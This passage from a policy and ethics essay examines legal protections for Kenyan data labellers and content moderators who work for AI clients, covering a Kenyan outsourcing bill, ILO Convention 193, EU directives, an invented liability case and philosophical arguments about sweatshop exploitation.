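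### The petition and the bill's progress

In 2025, 35 tech workers, including content moderators and ride-hailing workers, asked the High Court to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill. Hapa Kenya's *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* (2025) reports their claim that the Senate had held no public hearings. The workers also said that Meta and Sama had lobbied for the bill after losing their appeal.

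*How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed 36 petitioners' challenge to the bill in June 2026. The judge called the petition "premature, speculative and legally unsustainable" because the bill is not yet a law that a court can review. Mwamuye did not decide whether the Senate had consulted the public properly, so the workers could presumably return to court if the bill passes.

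Ichung'wah told MPs that the public had already been consulted, because the bill's provisions were originally part of the Finance Bill of 2024. An opposition MP, Ojiambo Oundo, doubted that the Assembly's trade committee had ever received the bill for public consultation. Parliament considered the Finance Bill before the Court of Appeal ruled on Meta. If it contained the outsourcing clauses, they cannot have begun as a response to that ruling, though the petitioners suggest they did. They could still have been a response to earlier stages of the moderators' cases.

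The Senate gave the bill its third reading on 7 August 2025. The National Assembly debated it on 30 June 2026 but adjourned the same day because a committee was still working on it, and the House was due to return on 28 July. In late November, Mzalendo's bill tracker still showed no presidential assent, so the bill does not appear to be law, although the tracker does not record its progress in the National Assembly.

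Some published accounts already treat the outsourcing bill as law, probably because it shares its name with another bill. Ruto signed a different Business Laws (Amendment) Bill on 11 December 2024, which dealt with banking, microfinance and special economic zones, according to EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025). Even in the June debate, two MPs praised the outsourcing bill for giving powers to the Central Bank, although it does not mention the bank.

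### The convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions (Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*). The convention covers pay, safety and health, social security, management by algorithm and the correct classification of workers (Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026).

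ILO Convention No. 193 applies to both employees and the self-employed, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work among the kinds of work the convention addresses. Someone who labels images through Remotasks should therefore be covered, even if her contract classifies her as an independent contractor. Sama's office staff probably would not be, because an outsourcing firm with ordinary employees is not obviously a digital labour platform.

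The conference had also planned a non-binding recommendation to guide governments alongside the convention. The ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026) refers to new "standards" in the plural, which suggests that the recommendation passed too, but reports of the vote do not make this clear.

An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification. As of early December 2026, no country seems to have announced a ratification, so the convention does not yet protect anyone. The lack of ratifications is unsurprising less than six months after the vote.

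### The two European directives

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to find, prevent and remedy harm to people, such as unsafe working conditions, in their own operations and supply chains. EU lawmakers agreed in 2025 to delay the directive and exempt most of the companies it had covered. The final revision entered into force on 18 March 2026 (DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*).

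An EU company now has to comply with the CSDDD only if it has more than 5,000 employees and a net turnover above €1.5 billion. The earlier thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. A non-EU company, such as an American developer, must comply if its turnover inside the EU exceeded €1.5 billion in the preceding financial year, regardless of how many employees it has, according to CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD*.

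Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the rules into national law, and companies must follow them from 26 July 2029. The maximum penalty is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026)). Whether an injured worker can claim damages will depend on each country's law.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, starts sooner, as member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires them to presume that platform workers are employees when the facts show that the platform controls them, and it restricts automated monitoring and dismissal. It covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it can protect a labeller in Lisbon who works for an American platform but not one in Nairobi who does the same tasks for that platform.

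### An invented case

Suppose that Larkfield, an AI company in California, earns €10 billion a year, €2 billion of it in the EU. It buys labels from an intermediary in Texas, which passes the work to a firm in Nairobi. The firm employs Wanjiru in its office to label violent videos, without any counselling. In 2030 a doctor diagnoses her with post-traumatic stress disorder. Her options are as follows:

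1. **The Nairobi firm.** It is her employer, so Kenyan employment and safety law bind it. She can sue it in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, and if the bill has passed, the firm cannot blame Larkfield.
2. **The intermediary.** It signed no contract with her. She could name it in a Kenyan suit, but she would need evidence that it controlled her work or knew of the danger. If it sells little in Europe, the due diligence directive does not bind it.
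3. **Larkfield, in Kenya.** The Court of Appeal's ruling on Meta would help her to reach a trial. She would then have to prove that Larkfield did business in Kenya and shared responsibility for her conditions. Clause 11 would give Larkfield a further defence.
4. **Larkfield, before a European regulator.** Its EU sales exceed €1.5 billion, and the duty extends to indirect suppliers, so the intermediary does not remove it. Wanjiru or her union could report the firm's lack of counselling. The regulator could fine Larkfield up to €300 million, but the fine would not compensate her.
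5. **Larkfield, in a European court.** She could claim damages only if national law allowed it and the court accepted a case against an American company. The court would usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened, which is Kenya.
6. **Larkfield, in the United States.** The statute that the Kano families used against Pfizer is no longer available to her. She could try an ordinary negligence claim under state law, but the judge might decide that the case belonged in Kenya.

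She could not sue anybody under the ILO convention as things stand. If Kenya ratified it, the convention would become part of Kenyan law under the country's constitution, but as an office employee she would probably fall outside it. Small changes to the facts alter her position considerably:

| Change to the example | EU due diligence directive | EU Platform Work Directive | ILO convention, if her country ratifies it |
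|---|---|---|---|
| None | Binds Larkfield | Does not cover her | Probably does not cover her |
| She works from home through an online platform | Binds Larkfield | Does not cover her | Covers her |
| She does that platform work from Lisbon | Binds Larkfield | Covers her | Covers her |
| Larkfield's EU turnover is €1 billion | Does not bind Larkfield | Does not cover her | Probably does not cover her |
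| The harm happens in 2028 | Does not yet bind Larkfield | Does not cover her | Probably does not cover her |

Before the revision, the directive would have covered the company in the fourth row. A developer of that size could now buy a great deal of labelling in Nairobi without any European duty to ask how the labellers are treated.

Wanjiru's best chance of compensation is still in the Nairobi courts, where the moderators' cases have taken years. European regulators could act under the directive without waiting for her to win, so it is better suited to preventing further injuries than to compensating her.

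### Whether stricter law drives the work away

Supporters of the Kenyan bill fear that clients will leave a country that makes them liable. Labelling needs little more than computers, an internet connection and people who can read the instructions, so a client can move it much more easily than a factory. If Kenya alone becomes riskier for clients, they can order the same labels from Uganda or Ghana. Kenyan workers then lose their jobs, and workers in the new country face the same material with no better protection.

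Some evidence supports this. Ruto says Sama was ready to leave, and Meta's moderation did move to Ghana. Mutemi, who wants stricter rules, also thinks the threat works, and told Silva and Norigami that governments are now "scared because they have seen what Meta did in Kenya". But Sama had an interest in telling the president that lawsuits might drive it out, and lower pay in Ghana could also explain the move. No study seems to have measured how much labour law affects where companies send data work.

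Companies also threaten to leave when they have no intention of doing so. When Kenya proposed to cap ride-hailing commissions at 15 per cent, Uber and Bolt warned that the country would lose foreign investment and "tens of thousands of economic opportunities". The government settled on 18 per cent. Uber challenged the rules in court, then dropped the case and said it would comply, although a drivers' union has since accused both companies of charging more than the cap. Uber stayed, but this is weak evidence that labelling companies would, because a ride-hailing company has to operate where its passengers are.

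The cost of safeguards alone is unlikely to make a client move. On the OpenAI contract, doubling the agents' take-home pay would have cost roughly a tenth of what the client paid. Moving also means training a new team in another country before its labels are reliable. The prospect of damages is a stronger reason to leave, since the 2023 group's claims against Meta and the contractors run to tens of millions of dollars. A law that set out exactly what care a client must provide might therefore drive away fewer clients than one that left judges to decide after workers had fallen ill.

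Other host countries may also raise their standards. In January 2026 a Philippine Senate committee discussed a bill to protect outsourcing workers (UNTV News, *Senate move to bolster safeguards for BPO workforce*, 2026). If several large host countries raised their standards, clients would gain less by moving their work, but a client would still need to find only one country that had not raised its standards.

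Placing the due diligence duty on the client avoids much of this problem. Larkfield would owe the same duty if it moved Wanjiru's work to Kampala or Accra, because the duty depends on its sales in Europe. To escape it, Larkfield would have to give up €500 million of those sales, a quarter of the total. GIZ calls for binding international standards to stop companies from choosing a country for its weak rules.

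The reply has limits, even for companies above the threshold. Larkfield might decide that Kenya was a liability and move the work to Portugal, or have another model do it. Either choice would protect Kenyans from the videos but cost them their wages. Larkfield could also comply only on paper, by writing counselling into its contract with the intermediary without paying more for the labels. The Nairobi firm would then have to pay for counsellors out of its margin or its workers' wages, or break the promise. To catch this, a regulator would need to see the contract's price as well as its terms, and ask workers whether the counsellors existed.

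## Is harmful work wrong if workers choose it and gain from it?

Kenyan workers earn no wages from a client that has left the country to escape its laws, or from one that never hired there. Defenders of offshoring say that people take this work because it is better than their other options, so a company that offers it helps them even if the work is unpleasant and poorly paid. This argument comes from a debate about sweatshops, which are factories with very low pay or dangerous conditions. It is harder to answer than the claim that a client meets local standards, because it is based on the workers' own decisions.

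### The case for offering the job

Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, puts the argument roughly as follows:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, though from a short list of poor options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer the job to everything else on the list.
3. Taking the job away would therefore probably harm them.
4. The choice is also free enough that taking the job away would violate their autonomy.
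5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or violate their autonomy.
6. Other things being equal, it is therefore wrong to take the job away.

The argument about harm works even if poverty leaves people little real freedom. Zwolinski compares their situation to a mugging, where the victim does not give up his wallet freely, but a bystander who stopped the victim from handing it over would only put his life at risk. The argument about autonomy resembles the case for religious freedom. People may try to talk a neighbour out of his faith, but they may not force him to give it up, even if he would be better off without it.

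Zwolinski concludes only that governments and boycotters should not remove the jobs, and a strong enough reason could override that conclusion. He does not show that employers treat their workers well, or even permissibly. But his conclusion applies to more than outright bans, because minimum wages, safety rules and stricter enforcement of existing law can also raise costs until a company leaves. An industry-wide limit on labellers' exposure could have the same effect.

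Zwolinski also finds it odd that critics blamed Nike for paying its Indonesian factory workers too little, while few blamed it for doing nothing for farm workers, who were poorer. In 1996 workers at Nike's plant in Serang earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Similarly, a developer that buys all its labels in California does nothing for anyone in Nairobi, yet nobody accuses it of exploiting Kenyans.

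The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a book on exploitation in 1996, named the idea behind this puzzle the non-worseness principle. Under this principle, dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than leaving them alone if the deal makes them better off, they consent to it and it harms nobody else.

### How both sides can gain from an unfair deal

Wertheimer also discussed a court case about a ship in distress. The master of a nearby tug would throw it a rope only for £1,000. The ship's master agreed, then sued after the rescue, and the court gave him back £800. The deal had left the ship's owner much better off than no rescue would have, but in Wertheimer's analysis it was still unfair, because the tug's master ought to have offered the rescue at a reasonable price. A deal should therefore be compared with what each side owed the other, which may be more than nothing.

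An invented example shows how this applies to wages. Suppose a labeller in Nairobi could earn $1.50 an hour in a call centre. If she fully understood what violent material would do to her, she would want another $1.50 an hour to put up with it, so she breaks even at $3. An hour of her labels is worth $13 to the client after all its other costs. Together they gain $10 from each hour she works, and her wage determines how they divide it.

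| Hourly wage (invented) | Labeller's gain | Client's gain | Labeller's share of the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | −$0.50 | $10.50 | None, because she loses |
| $3.50 | $0.50 | $9.50 | 5% |
| $8.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50% |

At $3.50 both sides gain and both would agree, but the client keeps 95 per cent of the gain. A fair split need not be equal, since the client may have taken risks that the labeller did not. But mutual gain does not justify $3.50 in particular, because both sides would also gain at $8.

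Unlike higher wages, safeguards can increase the combined gain of the client and the labeller. Suppose counselling and shorter exposure cost the client 50 cents an hour and reduce the harm to the labeller from $1.50 to 50 cents. The combined gain then rises from $10 to $10.50. At a wage of $3.50, the labeller's gain triples to $1.50 and the client keeps $9.

According to Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, Wertheimer considered a division fair if it matched the shares the two sides would have had in a hypothetical competitive market. This test fits the tug case, because rival tugs would have charged less. In the Nairobi case, it gives clients a further defence, because tens of thousands of people apply for jobs at Sama and competition among them could push the wage close to $3. Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, points out that defenders of low wages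 rely on this idea of a distorted market price as well as on the non-worseness principle, so refuting the principle would not completely defeat their argument.

The philosopher Ruth Sample has called Wertheimer's test conservative, and it does take for granted the poverty that makes people willing to work for so little. The test also gives real clients less support than it seems to, because a competitive market requires both sides to know what they are trading, and many data workers did not know.

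### Consent without disclosure

Suppose the labeller in the invented example thinks she is applying for a customer service job. She believes she breaks even at $1.50 an hour, so she accepts $2.50, expecting to gain a dollar an hour. In fact she loses 50 cents an hour. Her choice is good evidence of which job she prefers, given how she understands them, but not of how the real job will affect her.

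Zwolinski acknowledges that some hazards are hard to foresee, but replies that some workers do know about them and that governments can require employers to disclose more without abolishing the job. These are good arguments against banning labelling. They also give governments good reason to require honest job descriptions and to void confidentiality agreements that keep former moderators from warning applicants.

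*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* also puts valid consent first, arguing that people probably do give it in many standard examples of exploitation and that these deals may then not be wrong at all. A client could use this argument only if its contractors had told applicants what they would see.

An employer can also change a worker's options. Zwolinski cites a 2000 report by El Salvador's labour ministry, which found that none of the country's 229 export factories had a union with a collective contract. Employers had fired and blacklisted people who tried to organise. He argues that for most applicants such changes have already happened, so the job is still better than their remaining options.

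This reply does not fit Mahlet Yilma, the Facebook moderator who learned what her job was only after moving from Ethiopia to Nairobi. By then the move had changed her options. Her decision to stay showed at most that she preferred moderation to unemployment in a foreign country, which was not the choice she had faced at home.

### What a client owes the people it hires

Suppose the labeller knows exactly what the work involves and accepts $3.50. If the client does wrong by paying so little, it must owe her something that it does not owe a stranger. Under what Wertheimer called the interaction principle, people who benefit others by dealing with them take on special responsibilities towards them. Many ordinary judgements depend on a principle like this. For example, a landlord who lets a flat to a homeless family does more for them than an owner who keeps a flat empty, but the landlord still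 has to tell them that the boiler leaks gas.

Zwolinski thinks the arguments for the principle are weak. One is that a company can help its own workers more effectively than outsiders can. He replies that anyone can send money to poor people through a charity. Sample argues that exploiting people degrades them in a way that neglecting them does not. Zwolinski answers that the people we neglect are just as valuable, so ignoring them completely can hardly be less wrong than exploiting them.

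His reply about money is fair about wages but fails for safeguards. Anyone could donate to a labeller in Nairobi, but only the client and its contractor can blur the images she sees, shorten her queue or tell her what is in it.

Zwolinski thinks that low pay violates nobody's rights, but that a manager who rapes or threatens a worker exploits her even if she would still rather keep the job. He leaves open which other working conditions violate rights. Exposing a worker to avoidable psychological harm seems closer to abuse than to low pay, because the employer injures her rather than just declining to pay her more.

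In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) defends what he calls the "Reasonable View", that an employer can wrong a worker through a deal that benefits them both, although outsiders should perhaps do nothing to prevent it. Someone who accepts this can agree with Zwolinski about bans and still say that the client should pay more. But on this view, showing that a client acted wrongly does not by itself show that a government should forbid the deal.

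How far a government can raise the labeller's pay depends partly on the client's alternatives. In the invented example, suppose the client could buy the same labels in another country at $3.50 an hour, and that moving would cost it the equivalent of another $1 an hour. It would then stay in Nairobi at any wage up to $4.50. A legal minimum of $4 would help the labeller, but with a minimum of $8 she would lose the job unless the other country had the same rule.

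Economists and philosophers disagree about how often real rules have this second effect. In *Sweatshops*, Sollars and Englander worry that critics of sweatshops have misread the economic evidence. They were answering critics including Preiss, who had argued that the defence of sweatshops fails on moral grounds even if its economics is right.

### Undue inducement and fair benefits

Research ethics committees worry about paying people too much as well as too little. Undue inducement means using money to get people to join a study they would otherwise oppose. Exploitation, in this setting, means paying them less than their contribution deserves. Raising the payment seems to reduce exploitation but make undue inducement worse. *Participant compensation in global health research* (Saleh, Sambakunsi and colleagues, 2020) treats both as possible forms of ethics dumping.

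Saleh and colleagues studied smoke in a village near Blantyre, Malawi. Researchers spent two to three weeks with each of six households and gave each household 8,000 kwacha, about six days' pay at the minimum wage. The team had first planned only a fund for the whole village, but Malawian guidance required a payment of about this size. Later the team wanted more people to carry air monitors for 24 hours without pay. Villagers objected that this was unjust when others had received money, and the team agreed to pay each carrier 8,000 kwacha.

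Many people then volunteered, and a few still declined. The researchers saw no evidence of undue inducement, though they acknowledged that motives were hard to judge because people didn't want to seem obstructive.

Carrying a small monitor for a day is inconvenient but not very dangerous, so it hardly matters if people do it for the money. High pay is more worrying when it leads people to accept a serious risk that they have misjudged. Employers can largely avoid this problem by first reducing the danger to a level that would be acceptable at any wage, and then paying well.

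The text labellers who worked for OpenAI in Nairobi could have made both complaints. Their basic pay was too low, and the bonus for explicit material made it expensive to refuse the worst texts. Sama, their employer, could have solved both problems by including the bonus in their basic salary.

Research ethicists have also debated what a whole community should receive from a study. An older rule was that sponsors should make a successful drug reasonably available in the country where they tested it. Participants in a 2001 conference on research in developing countries thought this too narrow, since a community might prefer a clinic or trained staff to a drug. Under their "fair benefits" proposal, the community would consider everything that participants and the wider population receive during and after a study, and decide whether it is enough. Sponsors would publish their agreements so that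 other communities could compare them.

The philosophers Alex London and Kevin Zollman object that this turns research into an auction. A sponsor that can work in any of several poor countries will tend to choose the one that asks for the least, so each country has a reason to ask for less than its neighbours. The same objection applies to data work, since Muldoon and colleagues note that clients can move their orders for a small saving. Published agreements would help host countries resist this pressure, but a minimum standard in every country would help more, because no host could underbid it.

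### Field experiments in Nairobi and Ethiopia

Whether these jobs make people better off is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it by offering jobs at random. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) randomly assigned 1,115 young applicants from poor areas to three groups. The control group had 281 people, 286 received a ten-day course in digital skills, and 548 received the course and a referral for a job at Sama.

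About two and a half years later, people in the job group earned 37 per cent more than the control group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The earnings gain was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. People in the job group also rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Only half of them had ever worked at Sama, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The course alone produced no clear gain in earnings.

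This is good evidence that Sama's jobs helped many people, and it supports the claim that taking such jobs away would do harm. Much of the gain came from having more work, since average hours rose by 22 per cent and earnings per hour by only about 12 per cent. The small rise in hourly earnings may matter little to someone who would otherwise be unemployed, but it does not suggest that Sama shared its clients' gains generously.

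The study is much less informative about harmful content. The work it describes is tagging and annotating images, classifying data and building datasets. It reports life satisfaction but no measure of trauma. The same 37 per cent rise in earnings might not compensate a moderator who developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

An experiment in Ethiopia did measure health. For *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health*, Blattman and Dercon worked with five firms that made products such as clothing and shoes or grew flowers and vegetables. They randomly divided 947 applicants, four fifths of them women, into three groups. They offered 304 people a factory job, gave 285 people $300 and some business training, and used the other 358 as a control group.

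After a year, people offered the job were no more likely to be employed and earned no more than the control group, but they had significantly more health problems. Most who took the job left within months. The $300 grant raised earnings by a third.

For *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth*, Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020) interviewed the applicants again after about five years. They found that the grant no longer raised earnings and that the damage to health from factory work was no longer visible. Only about one in six people still worked in a factory, even among those who had received an offer.

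These results weaken Zwolinski's inference that workers benefit from the jobs they choose. The Ethiopian applicants wanted factory jobs, yet after a year those who did not get an offer were no poorer than those who did, and were healthier. The jobs may still have been useful, since many applicants took them to get through a difficult period and could leave when they found something better. Blattman and colleagues also cite another Ethiopian experiment in which factory jobs raised earnings and employment in the short run, so whether workers benefit probably depends on the firm and the applicants.

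Moderating harmful content could be worse than factory work for two reasons. A factory worker who finds the job too hard can quit before it does lasting damage, but a moderator may learn what the job is like by watching something she cannot forget. The Ethiopians who were offered a job also did only about three more months of factory work than the control group, while some Nairobi moderators worked for years. The Ethiopians' recovery is therefore weak evidence that moderators will recover too.

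Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with moderation jobs. A firm with more informed applicants than places could hire by lottery, and researchers could then track the earnings and mental health of those hired and those turned away for several years. An ethics committee would probably require exposure limits and independent counselling, so the results would show whether moderation with these protections leaves people better off. That is more useful for a client to know than the effect of moderation without them.

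### The benefit to users

A client can also argue that even if labelling harms some workers, it may spare millions of users from violent posts and keep chatbots from describing child abuse. This is a serious reason to do the work, because an unfiltered system could cause more suffering than the labelling does.

The defence does not cover data work that only improves a consumer product, such as Meta's glasses. Even where the work does make users safer, that justifies only having a filter, and the client still has to justify how it was made. If two filters work equally well, users are about as safe whether or not the labellers had counselling and short shifts, so users' safety cannot be the reason for leaving these out.

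A large number of users strengthens the case for protection. Suppose 1,000 labellers each work 2,000 hours a year and safeguards cost 50 cents an hour, as in the earlier example, for a total of $1 million a year. If the filter serves 100 million people, protecting the labellers costs one cent per user per year. The more users a client cites, the more people could share the cost. Similarly, societies consider firefighters' work valuable enough to justify buying them good equipment.

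Some harm will remain even with good safeguards, and the number of people the work protects does not determine which workers should bear that harm. Language is sometimes a reason to choose workers in a particular place, as it was for the Amharic posts that moderators reviewed in Nairobi, but it is a much weaker reason for the English text that OpenAI sent there.

Reserving the English work for Americans would take away jobs that some Kenyans would choose with full knowledge of the risk. A client could instead hire in both countries and give all workers the same weekly limit on exposure, warnings and right to move to other work without losing pay. Kenyans who wanted the job could still take it, and the client could no longer give the worst material to the workers least able to refuse.
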